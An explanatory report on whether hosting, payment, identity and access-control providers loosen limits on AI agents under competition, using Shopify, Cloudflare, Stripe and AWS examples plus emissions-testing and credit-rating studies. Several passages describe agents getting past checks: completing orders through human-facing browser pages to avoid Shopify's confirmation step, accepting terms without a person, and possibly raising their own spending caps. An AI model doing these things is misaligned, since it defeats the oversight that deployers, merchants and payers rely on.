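# Whether infrastructure providers compete to loosen limits on AI agents

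## The services an AI agent depends on and the limits their providers set

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as buying goods, logging in to websites or deploying code, with little step-by-step direction. Its deployer, the person or company that puts it to work, rarely owns everything it needs. The agent runs on another company's computers, pays through another company's payment system and visits websites whose owners can block it. Infrastructure providers are the companies that sell these services to many deployers, and each can attach conditions, such as requiring a person to approve a purchase or the agent to show whom it acts for. A limit is a condition that the provider itself enforces.

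The providers that set these limits also want the business that agents bring. A deployer who dislikes one provider's limit may move to a laxer provider, and a provider that expects this may relax the limit first. If providers keep loosening their limits in response to one another, each because it would lose customers by holding out, they are in a race to the bottom. Whether and where such a race is happening depends on what agents need from these companies and what the companies can refuse them.

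### One job and the companies it passes through

Suppose a small firm wants its agent to put up a web page that compares prices for desk lamps and then order the cheapest lamp. The agent has to rent a server, register a domain, buy price data and place an order in an online shop.

The server comes from a hosting company. Cloudflare (2026), which sells hosting, domain names and protection against unwanted traffic, announced on 30 April that an agent can open an account, start a subscription and obtain the credential it needs to deploy code, once a person has accepted the terms of service. Stripe, a payments company, attests to the deployer's identity and gives Cloudflare a token it can bill, so the agent never receives the card number. The domain comes from a registrar, in this case also Cloudflare.

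To get the price data, the agent may have to go through a traffic-control service that the website chose. *The Good Bot, the Bad Bot, and the Next Era of Commerce*, a blog post by the web agency Shero Commerce, describes one such service, Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, which answers AI bots with the web's "payment required" status code unless their operators have an arrangement in place. The agent might pay for data with stablecoins (digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value) through x402, an open protocol for paying inside an ordinary web request, or with a stand-in for a card number. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, cites Mastercard Agent Pay, which lets an agent pay with such a stand-in within limits that someone has authorized.

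The lamp shop runs on Shopify, which provides merchants with software for storefronts and checkouts. The agent can search the catalogue, fill a cart and, if it identifies itself, prepare a checkout, but it usually stops there. When a checkout needs the buyer's input, Shopify instructs developers to send the buyer a link to complete the purchase on the shop's own page.

The job has passed through four layers, or kinds of service: hosting (with domains), payment, identity, and control of access to websites. One company can work in several layers. Stripe handled both identity and payment, and Cloudflare handled hosting, domain registration and access control. The deployer does not choose every provider. It picks the host, but the lamp shop picked Shopify, and the owner of the price data picked the access-control provider. If the firm moved its page to another host, its agent would still be subject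 to Cloudflare's limits at every site that uses Cloudflare to control traffic.

### Human steps, caps, identification and blocks

By default, an agent using Shopify's checkout cannot complete an order until a person confirms it. In *How can a Token-tier UCP client obtain permission to call complete_checkout?*, a thread on Shopify's developer forum, Peter_Amadon asked how a gifting service could finish orders without that step. A Shopify employee replied that the company grants permission case by case and has no public application for it. A merchant cannot grant it alone. The agent's credential must carry Shopify's permission, and the shop must have enabled the agent's sales channel, which it can do only for agents that Shopify has accepted for direct checkout. Shopify can therefore prevent an unattended order even when the buyer, developer and merchant all want it. Merchants can also have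 their own reasons for requiring a person. UCP's *Checkout Capability*, part of the shared commerce protocol that Shopify's tools follow, includes a case in which a high-value order goes back to the buyer for review.

A cap lets the agent act freely up to a set amount. In the Cloudflare sign-up, Stripe sets a default maximum of $100 a month that an agent can spend with any one provider. The deployer can raise this cap, so it protects better against a runaway agent than against a careless deployer. It also applies to each provider separately, so an agent buying from ten providers could spend $1,000 a month under the default.

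Shopify applies its strictest rate limits to automated visitors that do not sign their requests, according to its notice *Bots and agents should identify themselves via Web Bot Auth* (7 May 2026). Visitors that sign with Web Bot Auth, a method based on registered cryptographic keys, qualify for higher limits.

Shopify's *Auth and rate limiting* similarly sets out three tiers of access to its shopping tools for agents. An anonymous agent can search and fill a cart. An agent that signs its requests can also prepare a checkout. Only an agent with a Shopify-issued credential can complete a checkout, and then only with the special permission. Agents in this top tier must send the buyer's internet address with every tool call to a shop. A call made with no buyer present, such as one from a job scheduled overnight, fails. This rule partly substitutes for a human step, although a valid address does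 not prove that anyone is at the keyboard.

A provider can block an agent outright. According to Shero Commerce, Cloudflare blocks a list of AI crawlers by default, including those of Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic, unless they have an explicit exception. Crawlers only collect pages, but a provider that can recognize and block them can do the same to a shopping agent.

Modern Retail's *Shopify quietly sets boundaries for AI agents on merchant sites* (2025) reported that in July 2025 Shopify added a line to its merchants' robots.txt files, which give instructions to automated visitors. The line prohibited any process that completes a payment without a final review step. Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Adds Guardrails to Control Agentic Purchases* pointed out that such rules are not legally binding. An agent can ignore the file, but it can't complete a purchase while the checkout tool returns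 an error.

Even the enforced version of the human step applies only to agents that use Shopify's tools for agents. A deployer can try to avoid it by having an agent use the page made for people, as long as Shopify does not detect and stop this. In the forum thread that Peter_Amadon began, a company called CartAI wrote that it already completes Shopify orders by having agents work through a browser, and would switch to the official route if Shopify opened it.

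### Rules that the deployer cannot delete

A deployer can write much the same rules into the agent itself, such as requiring it to ask before paying, spend no more than $50, or stay off certain sites, but the deployer can also delete those rules. Shopify's confirmation step runs on Shopify's computers, so a deployer who dislikes it can comply, look for a way around it, or stop using Shopify.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes system-level interventions from agent infrastructure. System-level interventions change the agent's own behaviour, for example through training or prompts. Agent infrastructure consists of technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape its dealings with the world. In road traffic, driver training would be a system-level measure, while traffic lights and speed cameras would be infrastructure. The paper excludes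 cloud computing from agent infrastructure because it provides an agent's basic operation. A study of competition has to include it, since a cloud host can cap or refuse a customer just as a payment company can.

Chan and colleagues assign three functions to this infrastructure:

- Attribution connects actions and other information to a particular agent, its user or another responsible party. Shopify's signed requests and credentials do part of this.
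- Interaction covers the channels and rules through which an agent deals with others. It includes "oversight layers", which detect when someone should intervene and give that person a way to do so.
- Response means detecting harm and repairing it, for instance through incident reports or through "rollbacks" that undo an agent's action.

According to the paper, an oversight layer is useful to a deployer even if nobody else has one, but an agent's ID is useful only if other parties recognize it. The need for recognition favours companies that already have large networks, sometimes over smaller rivals with better designs. A dominant provider can also gain by refusing to recognize competitors' IDs. Once everyone depends on a poor standard, it is hard to leave. The paper's example is the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell one another where to send internet traffic. The protocol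 does not verify these announcements, and in 2008 a Pakistani internet provider that meant to block YouTube domestically brought it down worldwide. Even so, networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version.

The paper also suggests drawing agents into a separate channel by giving it higher rate limits than the pages made for people. Shopify's tiers work roughly this way. The paper warns that this opportunity might not last, because agents could soon learn to use human pages well. CartAI's browser orders suggest that agents can already do so for some purchases.

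Competition could raise standards. If shops and other counterparties deal only with agents certified for some desirable property, developers have a reason to build agents that earn the certificate. Chan and colleagues describe this as a race to the top. It depends heavily on whether certificates reliably indicate the property. They cite Benjamin Edelman's 2009 evidence on TRUSTe, which certified the privacy practices of websites. The certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than the uncertified ones. An easily obtained certificate can appeal most to those with something to hide. Chan and colleagues' paper catalogues possible designs and does not measure any market, so it cannot settle whether competition raises or lowers standards in practice.

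### Two changes that both pass for loosening

Loosening is a change that lets agents do more, or do the same with fewer checks. A provider can loosen a limit by removing a check without replacing it, or by replacing a human step with an automatically enforced cap. These two changes leave different risks, though they tend to sound alike in announcements.

Cloudflare's temporary accounts let an agent put a program online before anyone has signed up, which Cloudflare describes as "eliminating the signup barrier for agents". Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* sets out the limits. Cloudflare deletes the account and everything in it after 60 minutes unless a person signs in and claims it. A temporary account can hold one database of up to 100 MB, up to 1,000 static files and up to ten message queues. Before Cloudflare opens the account, the agent's side must complete a proof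 of work, a calculation whose only purpose is to make each request take computing effort. The documented example takes 16 million hash computations, each of which needs the result of the one before. Cloudflare also limits how quickly anyone can create these accounts.

The human step now comes before anything becomes permanent rather than before deployment, and caps limit the agent in the meantime. Whether this is a weaker safeguard depends on the harm. A fraudster who needs a fake login page for forty minutes may find a temporary account easier to get than an ordinary one, and can request another when it expires, subject to the rate limit and Cloudflare's abuse checks. If an agent misreads its instructions and starts creating databases, the caps probably do more than a sign-up form would, because a form doesn't restrict what the agent does afterwards.

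The same feature does come close to removing a limit. A platform that opens temporary accounts for its users must first have each user accept Cloudflare's terms. But when an agent uses Cloudflare's command-line tool, the tool prints a notice that continuing means acceptance, and the agent can continue without a person having seen the notice.

Besides counting the human steps that a provider has dropped, one has to look at what still stops the agent after the change and whether the deployer can switch that off too.

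### What to ask of each layer

A deployer's switching cost is the money, work and lost business involved in moving to another provider, and it can vary a great deal within one job. Stripe's catalogue puts services from several providers behind one login, so an agent can open an account with another listed provider by running a command. Moving a live database takes longer, and some things cannot be moved at all. Chan and colleagues note that a restaurant cannot transfer its Yelp profile to Google. An agent could likewise be unable to transfer its good record with one identity service to another.

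A substitute is another provider that the deployer can use because it is reachable, affordable and accepted by the other side. Counting the companies in a market can overstate the number of substitutes, because the other side may not accept all of them. Peter_Amadon's gifting service already had card credentials for its agent through a payments company called PayOS. But Shopify's card handler accepts only tokens that Shopify has issued, so the service could not use those credentials to complete an order through Shopify's tools.

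A provider's incentive to limit agents depends partly on who bears the loss when an agent does harm. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, finds that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act classifies systems by risk but does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its delegated authority. Older law covers some cases. US federal legislation, for example, lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card transactions. A payment company that must refund bad purchases has a reason to keep a spending cap even when a rival drops one, while a host that loses nothing when its customer's agent cheats a stranger has less reason to be strict. Putting the loss on providers also has a drawback. Chan and colleagues warn that if rollbacks are readily available, developers and users have weaker incentives to supervise their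 agents, and whoever operates the rollback bears the resulting losses.

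## When competition makes a provider relax a limit

A provider that relaxes a limit on AI agents gains customers and also causes some extra harm, such as fraud, spam or unexpected bills. It keeps the whole margin on the customers it gains, meaning what they pay minus what it costs to serve them. It usually pays for only part of the harm, because the rest falls on merchants, deployers or strangers. A provider that looks only at its own accounts will relax the limit if:

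margin on customers gained > provider's share of the harm × total added harm

Competition mainly affects the left side, because a provider with many rivals can take some customers from each, while a provider with no rivals has nobody to take them from. Liability affects the right side, because it determines how much of the harm the provider pays for. If relaxing a limit causes harm worth 150 and the provider is liable for 4% of it, the provider pays only 6.

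### A worked example with four providers

The numbers in this example are made up to show the mechanism. Four hosting companies each earn a margin of 25, for a total of 100. Each requires a person to approve every new account. Customers who account for 40% of each company's margin dislike this enough to move to any provider that drops the requirement. If several providers drop it, these customers divide evenly among them. The other 60% stay where they are. A provider that drops the requirement pays a flat cost, L, which is its share of the resulting harm.

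The first company to drop the requirement keeps its own 25 and takes 40% of the 75 its rivals were earning. That brings it to 55, a gain of 30, and leaves each rival with 15. If a second company follows, it splits the movable business of 40 with the first and goes from 15 to 35. Later companies gain less because they join a larger group sharing the same 40.

| Rivals that have already relaxed | Margin if this provider stays strict | Margin if it relaxes, before paying L | Gain |
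|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 55 | 30 |
| 1 | 15 | 35 | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 28.3 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 15 | 25 | 10 |

If L is above 30, no provider gains by relaxing, so all four providers stay strict. If L is between 10 and 30, some relax and the others don't. If L is below 10, all four relax.

If L is 5, the result is a race to the bottom. All four companies drop the requirement, the customers end up spread as evenly as before, and each company earns 20 instead of 25. They would all prefer that nobody had relaxed, but a company that restored the requirement alone would save 5 in costs and lose 10 in margin.

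If L is 25, only one company relaxes. It ends up with 30 after paying L, whereas a second company would pay 25 to gain 20. The companies don't race to relax, but every customer who wanted to avoid the approval step is now with the one that doesn't require it. A single lax provider can be enough to defeat a limit, even if all its rivals keep theirs.

The share of the harm that a provider pays for can determine which of these outcomes occurs. If each provider that relaxes causes harm worth 150 and pays 4% of it, L is 6 and all four relax. At 15%, L is 22.5 and one relaxes. At 25%, L is 37.5 and none relax, so it matters whether anyone can make providers pay for more of the harm.

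The more rivals a provider has, the more it can gain by being the first to relax a limit. If there are n providers of equal size and a share e of each rival's business moves to the first to relax, that provider gains e(n − 1) times its existing business. With e = 0.4, its business could grow by 40% if there are two providers, 120% if there are four and 360% if there are ten.

The last provider to relax wins back only the customers it had lost, which are a share e of its original business however many rivals it has. In a market worth 100, relaxing first is profitable if L is below 20 with two providers, or below 36 with ten. All providers will relax only if L is below 20 with two providers, or below 4 with ten. So if the cost is flat, adding providers makes it more likely that at least one relaxes the limit but less likely that they all do.

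### What the example leaves out

Reputation can raise L, because a host known for scam sites may lose customers who never minded the approval step. But a good reputation is worth only as much as the future profit it protects, and competition can shrink that profit. When it does, more competition both raises the gain from relaxing the limit and lowers L.

Real providers also differ in size. Suppose a newcomer has 5% of the market, the leader has 60%, and 40% of customers are still willing to move. By relaxing first, the newcomer could take 38 points of market share from its rivals, and the leader could take 16. At L = 30, only the newcomer relaxes. The newcomer probably also has less reputation to lose.

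A flat cost is unrealistic if harm grows with traffic. A lax provider might instead lose a fixed fraction of its margin to fraud and refunds. The first of the four companies would then relax its limit if that fraction was below about 55% (30 out of 55), and the last would follow if it was below 40% (10 out of 25). The fraction may rise as customers arrive, because those most eager to avoid a check can include people who intend to commit fraud.

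Regulation can add a fine to L or forbid the change. Foresight can also restrain a provider. In the example, each company takes its rivals' present limits as given, but a company that expects rivals to copy it within a week has little to gain from going first. At L = 15, for instance, a second company follows and each ends up with 20, less than the 25 it started with.

Finally, the example has a fixed pool of customers. A looser limit can also attract deployers that no provider served before, and even a monopolist would want them. A provider may therefore loosen a limit without pressure from rivals, so an announcement of a looser limit is weak evidence of a race.

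### Emissions tests in New York

The car inspection market in New York State is structured much like the example. The state requires emissions tests, licensed private garages perform them, and drivers choose the garage. A driver wants to pass, the garage wants the driver's future repair business, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no part in the transaction.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests that 11,423 garages and other facilities carried out from 2007 to 2010. It measured competition as the number of other facilities within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks), which averaged 1.6. It compared pass rates while accounting for the neighbourhood, the year, and each car's make, model, age and mileage.

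Each additional nearby facility was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher. About 7% of all tests ended in failure, so this is equivalent to roughly one failure in 80 becoming a pass. By the paper's estimate, at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no facility had had a rival within 0.2 miles.

Areas with many garages might have higher pass rates for reasons other than leniency, so the study looked for evidence that fear of losing customers was the cause. Some of the evidence comes from 442 facilities that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a university. These facilities have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of facilities nearby. Similarly, competition had no significant effect on whether luxury cars passed, and their owners were less likely to switch garages when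 others were close.

The test rules also offered a way to check whether garages were cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but this also resets several self-checks that the car's computer completes only after more driving. The rules let cars from model years 1996 to 2000 take the test with two of these checks incomplete, and cars from 2001 onwards with only one. Erasing the codes therefore works better on the older cars. For them, each additional nearby rival was associated with a pass rate 0.254 percentage points higher. For the newer cars, the association was close to zero. Better repairs at competing garages would not easily explain that difference.

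New facilities responded most to competition. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate by 0.073 percentage points at established facilities, and by a further 0.220 points at facilities in their first year. New facilities with no rivals nearby were stricter than other facilities. New facilities badly needed customers, since 40% closed within a year, and they could not offer a cheaper test because the state fixed the price (about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere).

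These results fit the example's prediction that movable customers and small providers matter, but they fit its prediction about the number of rivals less well. In the example, each additional rival increases the first mover's relative gain by the same amount. In New York, the first rival had about three times the average effect and later rivals had smaller effects, although pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth rival. The estimates for areas with many rivals are imprecise, so Bennett and colleagues could not rule out that each additional rival had the same effect.

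They also warn that they cannot prove causation, because garages choose where to open. Even if competition caused the whole difference, it did not lead garages to pass every car, since those with many rivals still failed more than 6%. The harm to the public may be larger than that failure rate suggests, because the dirtiest 1% of cars produce about a fifth of emissions and their owners have the most reason to seek a lenient garage.

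### Credit ratings and a disputed result

A credit rating agency grades how likely a company is to repay its debts. The company usually pays for the rating and wants a high one so that it can borrow more cheaply. Investors use the rating for free and want it to be accurate. For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the market. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

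In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested whether Moody's and S&P became more generous where they faced more competition. They used data from 1995 to 2006, when Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. When Fitch's share of an industry was 14 percentage points higher, company ratings were 0.19 steps higher on average, as if one company in five had moved up a step, such as from A− to A. When they compared each company only with itself and accounted for its finances, the effect fell to about one company in nine, with weaker statistical support.

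The ratings also became less informative. Companies with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated investment grade when competition was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. The evidence for this is limited, because the data contained only 186 defaults, 40 of them by companies rated investment grade.

Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency that expects large future profits has a reason to protect its reputation, even if that means annoying a client today, but the reason is weaker if a rival is going to take part of those profits anyway. They consider it less likely that companies shopped around for the best rating, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all publicly issued US corporate bonds whether or not the company paid. In the example, L stays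 the same however many providers there are, but if their explanation is right, a new rival lowers L as well.

The finding is disputed. Becker and Milbourn controlled for constant differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries at once. But a change within a particular industry could still have both raised its ratings and helped Fitch grow. They checked several possible changes, including in the industry's debt and profits, and found no sign that these explained Fitch's share. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition but controlled for industry effects that researchers cannot observe directly. They found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings.

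One of Becker and Milbourn's results is harder to explain by industry-wide changes. Within the same industry and year, the link between Fitch's share and higher ratings was stronger for companies with more debt, which have more reason to care about their rating. But an upturn that helped indebted companies most could also produce that pattern, so the American data alone do not settle whether competition inflated ratings. Hung, Kraft and colleagues also call the evidence inconclusive in *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards* (2019). They point out that a few large agencies have always dominated the US market, so competition there varies too little for a good test.

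They therefore turned to other countries, where S&P and Moody's compete with local agencies. Their summary of the later version, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rating Agencies’ Market Power Affects Credit Rating Standards* (2022), covers 26 countries from 1994 to 2019. Where the global agencies had larger market shares, their ratings were stricter. A typical difference in share (one standard deviation) was associated with ratings 0.118 steps lower, equivalent to about one company in ten dropping a step. The 2019 version, which measured market share by region instead of by country, estimated the effect outside the United States at 1.339 steps. Because the two estimates differ so much, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

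Their best evidence on causation comes from Japan. In 2007 the US securities regulator officially recognized two Japanese agencies, JCR and R&I, for reasons that had little to do with how S&P was rating Japanese companies. S&P then lost market share in Japan, and its ratings of Japanese companies rose compared with its ratings elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific. This is close to what we would expect if competition loosens standards, although it is one event in one country.

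Stricter ratings were not always better. CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that agencies with more market power missed fewer defaults but raised more false alarms. Investors blame an agency for being too optimistic but rarely for being too cautious, so a secure agency can be too harsh with little risk. Likewise, an infrastructure provider with few rivals could turn away harmless agents and lose little.

Which rival gains market share also seems to matter. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* looked at ratings of government debt from 2000 to 2016 and found that S&P and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after another agency, DBRS, did, even though DBRS appeared fairly lenient. Established firms therefore do not always copy a lenient rival, and in this case regulatory pressure also weakened the tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

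### The conditions for a race, applied to AI agents

The example and the two industries suggest four conditions for a race to the bottom. The paying customer must want the limit gone, and enough such customers must be able to switch providers. The people those customers deal with must accept what the laxer provider supplies, and the provider must pay for little of the resulting harm. The services that agents use meet these conditions to very different degrees.

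Deployers pay hosting companies, and some want fewer checks, so hosting resembles car inspection. Controlling access to websites is nearly the reverse, because the website's owner pays to keep unwanted visitors out and may leave a service that lets too many through. Competition for website owners should therefore favour stricter or more accurate blocking. Becker and Milbourn note a similar contrast in finance. They cite Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), who found that competition had good effects among stock analysts. The institutional investors who use analysts' recommendations also pay for them indirectly. Shopify's incentives are more mixed, because merchants pay it and may want both more orders from agents and fewer fraudulent ones.

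A deployer starting a new project can switch providers even more easily than a New York driver can switch garages. A company with a large live database is more like the luxury-car owner, who rarely changes garage. If providers respond to competition as the garages did, they are likely to loosen limits on sign-up and trial use before limits on established accounts. Cloudflare's temporary accounts fit that pattern, but they don't show that a rival prompted the change.

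Measuring this pressure takes more than market shares. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of carmakers that measured competition by both a company's market share and the number of similar models a buyer could choose instead of a given car. For agents, the equivalent of that second measure is the number of other providers a deployer could use instead.

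In New York, the state accepted a pass from any licensed garage, so a pass from the most lenient garage was as valid as one from the strictest. JCR and R&I became stronger rivals to S&P once the US regulator had recognized them. There is no guarantee that shops and banks will accept an AI agent's payment or identity credentials, as the case of the gifting service on Shopify's forum showed. If they refuse a lax identity provider's credentials, that provider has little to sell. A lax host is in a better position, because visitors can usually reach a web page whichever company hosts it.

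Who pays for the harm also varies by layer. New York's garages paid nothing towards the health costs of dirty air, but they risked their licences. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, at least one at every facility, and it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. This enforcement evidently did not stop the cheating. A hosting company that drops its own approval step usually risks no licence. Payment companies bear a more direct cost through refunds, and some banks have tightened their limits on agents.

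Harm also has to be discovered before it can hurt the provider. Many corporate bonds run for ten or twenty years, so a generous rating can look fine for a long time. *Economic Consequences of Bias in Fair Value Accounting* studied the Korean companies that estimate bond prices for financial institutions. After a new competitor entered, their estimates became more biased upwards, and the bias grew most for bonds that weren't being traded and so had no market price to expose it. Payment fraud by agents should be discovered much sooner, when a cardholder reads the bill. But someone cheated through a web page may never find out which company hosted it, let alone make that company pay.

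Applying the New York result directly to hosts is risky because the two cases differ in three ways. The first is that the state fixed the price of a test, so garages had few other ways to attract drivers, whereas hosts can compete on price, speed and features. This probably weakens the pressure to relax limits but doesn't remove it, because an agent working unattended can't sign up with a host that requires a person, whatever the discount.

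Lenient testing was also illegal, so garages had to hide it, whereas an infrastructure provider can advertise a looser limit. Advertising helps the provider win customers quickly, but it also lets rivals copy the change and lets merchants and banks decide whether to keep dealing with the provider's customers.

The biggest difference is that a garage could only pass or fail a car, whereas a provider can replace one check with another, as Cloudflare did with its temporary accounts. If the new check is more convenient and works as well as the old one, the provider gains customers without adding harm. But the same competitive pressure can also lead a provider to adopt a weaker check, and a provider that pays for little of the harm has little reason to find out whether it has done so.

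The behaviour of New York's newest garages is another reason not to judge a whole market by its leaders. A large host or payment company has an established business and reputation to protect, and it can gain relatively little by being the first to relax a limit. A start-up with few customers may see relaxing the same limit as its best chance of attracting more.

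## Hosting: how cloud companies compete for agents as customers

Web hosts have a new reason to make sign-up easy for software, because a host that agents can't use misses a growing part of the work. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, announced in June 2026 that coding agents triggered more than half of the deployments (new versions of programs put online) on its infrastructure, up from fewer than 3% six months earlier, according to TechIntelPro's *Vercel Brings New Agent Framework and Full-Stack Capabilities to Agentic Infrastructure* (2026). The figure is Vercel's own and probably overstates how much money agents bring in, because an agent may deploy many times in one session. It also doesn't show how many of these agents were working for new customers.

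Cloud hosts openly say they want agents as customers. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, says on Stripe's page for Stripe Projects, a tool for opening accounts with other software companies, that "your customer is increasingly the agent, not just the human behind it." An executive at Fly.io, a smaller host, recommends the tool because an agent can set up everything it needs without a person fetching credentials.

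### Opening an account through Stripe

The protocol that Cloudflare and Stripe launched on 30 April 2026 runs through this tool. A person has to sign in to Stripe before an agent can use it. If the sign-in opens a browser, Stripe instructs agents to stop and wait until the person has finished.

The agent then looks for a suitable service, a step the protocol calls discovery. It runs a command that returns a machine-readable catalogue of what each provider sells, and picks from it based on the task and the user's preferences. Cloudflare points out that the user doesn't need to know beforehand which services exist. The agent may therefore choose the host, so a host has to suit agents as well as the people who deploy them.

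In the authorization step, Stripe attests to the user's identity. If the user's email address already belongs to a Cloudflare account, Cloudflare asks the user to approve the agent's access through OAuth, a widely used method for letting one service act inside another. If it doesn't, Cloudflare creates an account without sending the user to a sign-up page and returns a credential that the agent can use. The approval screen protects existing customers from an agent they didn't mean to let in. New customers have no existing account to protect, but Cloudflare also knows the least about them, so it relies on Stripe to identify them.

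In the payment step, Stripe sends Cloudflare the billing token. If no payment method is on file, the agent asks the person for one. The agent can then register a domain or start a subscription, within the default cap of $100 a month.

InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* lists four actions that still need a person: signing in to Stripe, accepting terms of service, setting up billing, and deciding whether to merge the agent's code. The merge decision is up to the deployer, and no provider requires a person to make it. One sign-in and one card can cover every provider in the catalogue, so the only human step in opening later accounts may be accepting each provider's terms.

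### How firm the remaining checks are

In practice, even accepting the terms may not require a person. Cloudflare writes that humans must accept its terms, but Stripe's tool has an option that accepts a provider's terms without prompting. In *stripe-projects*, a published copy of Stripe's instructions for agents, the fix for an error about unaccepted terms is to rerun the command with that option. Under Stripe's terms for developers, dated 18 March 2026, deciding to obtain a service through Stripe Projects counts as accepting the provider's terms. That settles who is legally responsible, which may be all the host needs, but it doesn't ensure that a person has read the terms.

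The spending cap also offers less protection than it appears to. Patrick Hughes, a developer whose warnings InfoQ reports, describes an agent that retries a failed request overnight and runs up $400 on a task that should have cost $5. The default cap would stop those charges at $100 if they all came from one provider. But Stripe documents a command that changes the cap, with a way to skip the prompts, and agents use the same commands as people. Unless Stripe requires further confirmation, an agent could raise its own cap while trying to finish its task.

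A spending cap also doesn't prevent mistaken purchases that fall under it. A commenter on the forum Hacker News noticed that in Cloudflare's demonstration, the prompt specified the domain superseal.club, but the agent picked superseal.cc. Hughes notes that purchases like this can't be undone.

Stripe has been adding controls as well as removing steps. It announced that developers could set a different spending cap for each provider, see their spending with all providers in one place, and keep an agent's work in separate environments. These controls help a careful deployer, but the deployer decides whether to use them, so they do little to restrain someone who wants an agent to run without restrictions.

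Stripe applies the same default cap to every provider in its catalogue, so a host there can't attract deployers by offering a higher one. Competition over the cap would have to come from companies that take Stripe's place. Cloudflare lets any platform with signed-in users do this by vouching for a user's identity and having Cloudflare open an account. A payments company has its own reasons to know who its customers are, but a new coding platform might have confirmed little more than an email address. Cloudflare asks interested platforms to contact it, so it can turn some away. If it accepts nearly all of them, its check on new customers will be only as reliable as the weakest platform's.

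Another approach leaves more of the choice with the host. In May 2026 the login company WorkOS, in collaboration with Cloudflare, launched auth.md, an open protocol for registering agents. According to WorkOS, either the agent's identity provider vouches for the user, with no human interaction, or the agent triggers a one-time code that a person has to confirm. Each service decides which of these methods it accepts, so a host can adopt the protocol and still require a person to confirm. The host may find it hard to keep that requirement if its rivals accept agents without it.

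### Deploying before anyone signs up

Some hosts let an agent put a site online without an account. Netlify (2026), which hosts websites and web applications, introduced this feature on 27 March. The agent adds an option to the normal deployment command, and the site goes live. Netlify removes the site unless someone claims it within an hour. Its guide for coding agents, *Publishing and Updating Live Sites with the Netlify CLI*, describes the feature as suitable only for disposable previews.

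Cloudflare introduced its temporary accounts twelve weeks later, on 19 June, also with a one-hour limit. An agent doesn't need to know about them in advance, because Cloudflare's command-line tool displays the option to add if the agent tries to deploy without credentials. The agent can then deploy a program or website, test it, and replace it any number of times within the hour. Cloudflare (2026) said at the launch that the agent gets back a link to the live program and another for claiming the account.

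Besides capping storage and files, Cloudflare restricts where these programs can appear. They run at addresses under workers.dev, which Cloudflare owns, so an agent can't use a temporary account to put a page at a misspelling of a bank's domain name. The credential also works only for a limited set of products and operations.

Anyone who has the claim link can take ownership of the account. If an agent posts the link in a public log, a stranger could take over its deployer's work. Cloudflare therefore tells platforms to keep the link out of their logs and give it only to the intended user.

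By 26 August, Cloudflare had documented a second way to open temporary accounts, in which a platform creates them for its users from its own servers. This widened access considerably, because someone using a website builder doesn't have to see Cloudflare's tool at all. The time limit did not change, and the person must finish claiming the account before it expires, not just open the link.

EdgeOne, a web platform owned by the Chinese company Tencent, has a similar feature. In EdgeOne's *Quick Launch via Login-Free Deployment in WorkBuddy*, a user publishes a project to a temporary link without signing up and can later claim it as a permanent one.

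### What the largest clouds still require

When InfoQ reported on the Stripe protocol in May 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud still required a person to create the account and manage its credentials. AWS has since eased these steps, at least for some customers.

Standard sign-up for an AWS account requires an email address, a password, contact details, acceptance of the customer agreement, a payment method, and a code sent to a phone. The applicant may also have to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to exclude software. Activation usually takes minutes but can take up to 24 hours.

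*Updates to your AWS Sign-In experience* (Chowla, 2026) announced on 17 August that AWS was gradually introducing a new sign-up process for a limited number of customers. A customer can start with an existing Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon login, confirm an email code, set a password and enter contact details. AWS may still ask for payment information, but its published steps don't include a phone code.

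Customers who use the new sign-up can also set spend limits and run a script that connects an agent on their own computer to AWS, neither of which the standard sign-up offers, according to AWS's *Compare sign-up options*. By default, any program in a project in these accounts can reach all of that project's AWS resources. This saves beginners from setting up permissions, but it also means that a faulty program written by an agent can do more damage. Projects are separate from one another by default, which limits some of the damage.

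Google's billing requirements depend on the product. Developers need a Google Cloud project with billing enabled to run agents on its Agent Runtime service, according to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*. New users with a Gmail account can try the wider Agent Platform free for up to 90 days, within set quotas, without providing billing details, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in express mode overview*.

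| Route | What a person does first | What restrains use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare temporary account | Nothing, if the agent uses the command-line tool | Deletion after 60 minutes unless claimed, and small quotas |
| Netlify anonymous deployment | Nothing | Deletion after an hour unless claimed |
| New Cloudflare account through Stripe | Signs in to Stripe, accepts terms, adds a payment method | Default cap of $100 a month, which the deployer can change |
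| Google Agent Platform, express mode | Signs up with a Gmail account | Free quotas for up to 90 days |
| AWS, new sign-up | Uses an existing login, confirms an email code, enters contact details and perhaps payment details | Optional spend limit on the paid plan |
| AWS, standard sign-up | Enters contact and payment details, accepts the agreement, confirms a phone code | No spend limit of this kind |

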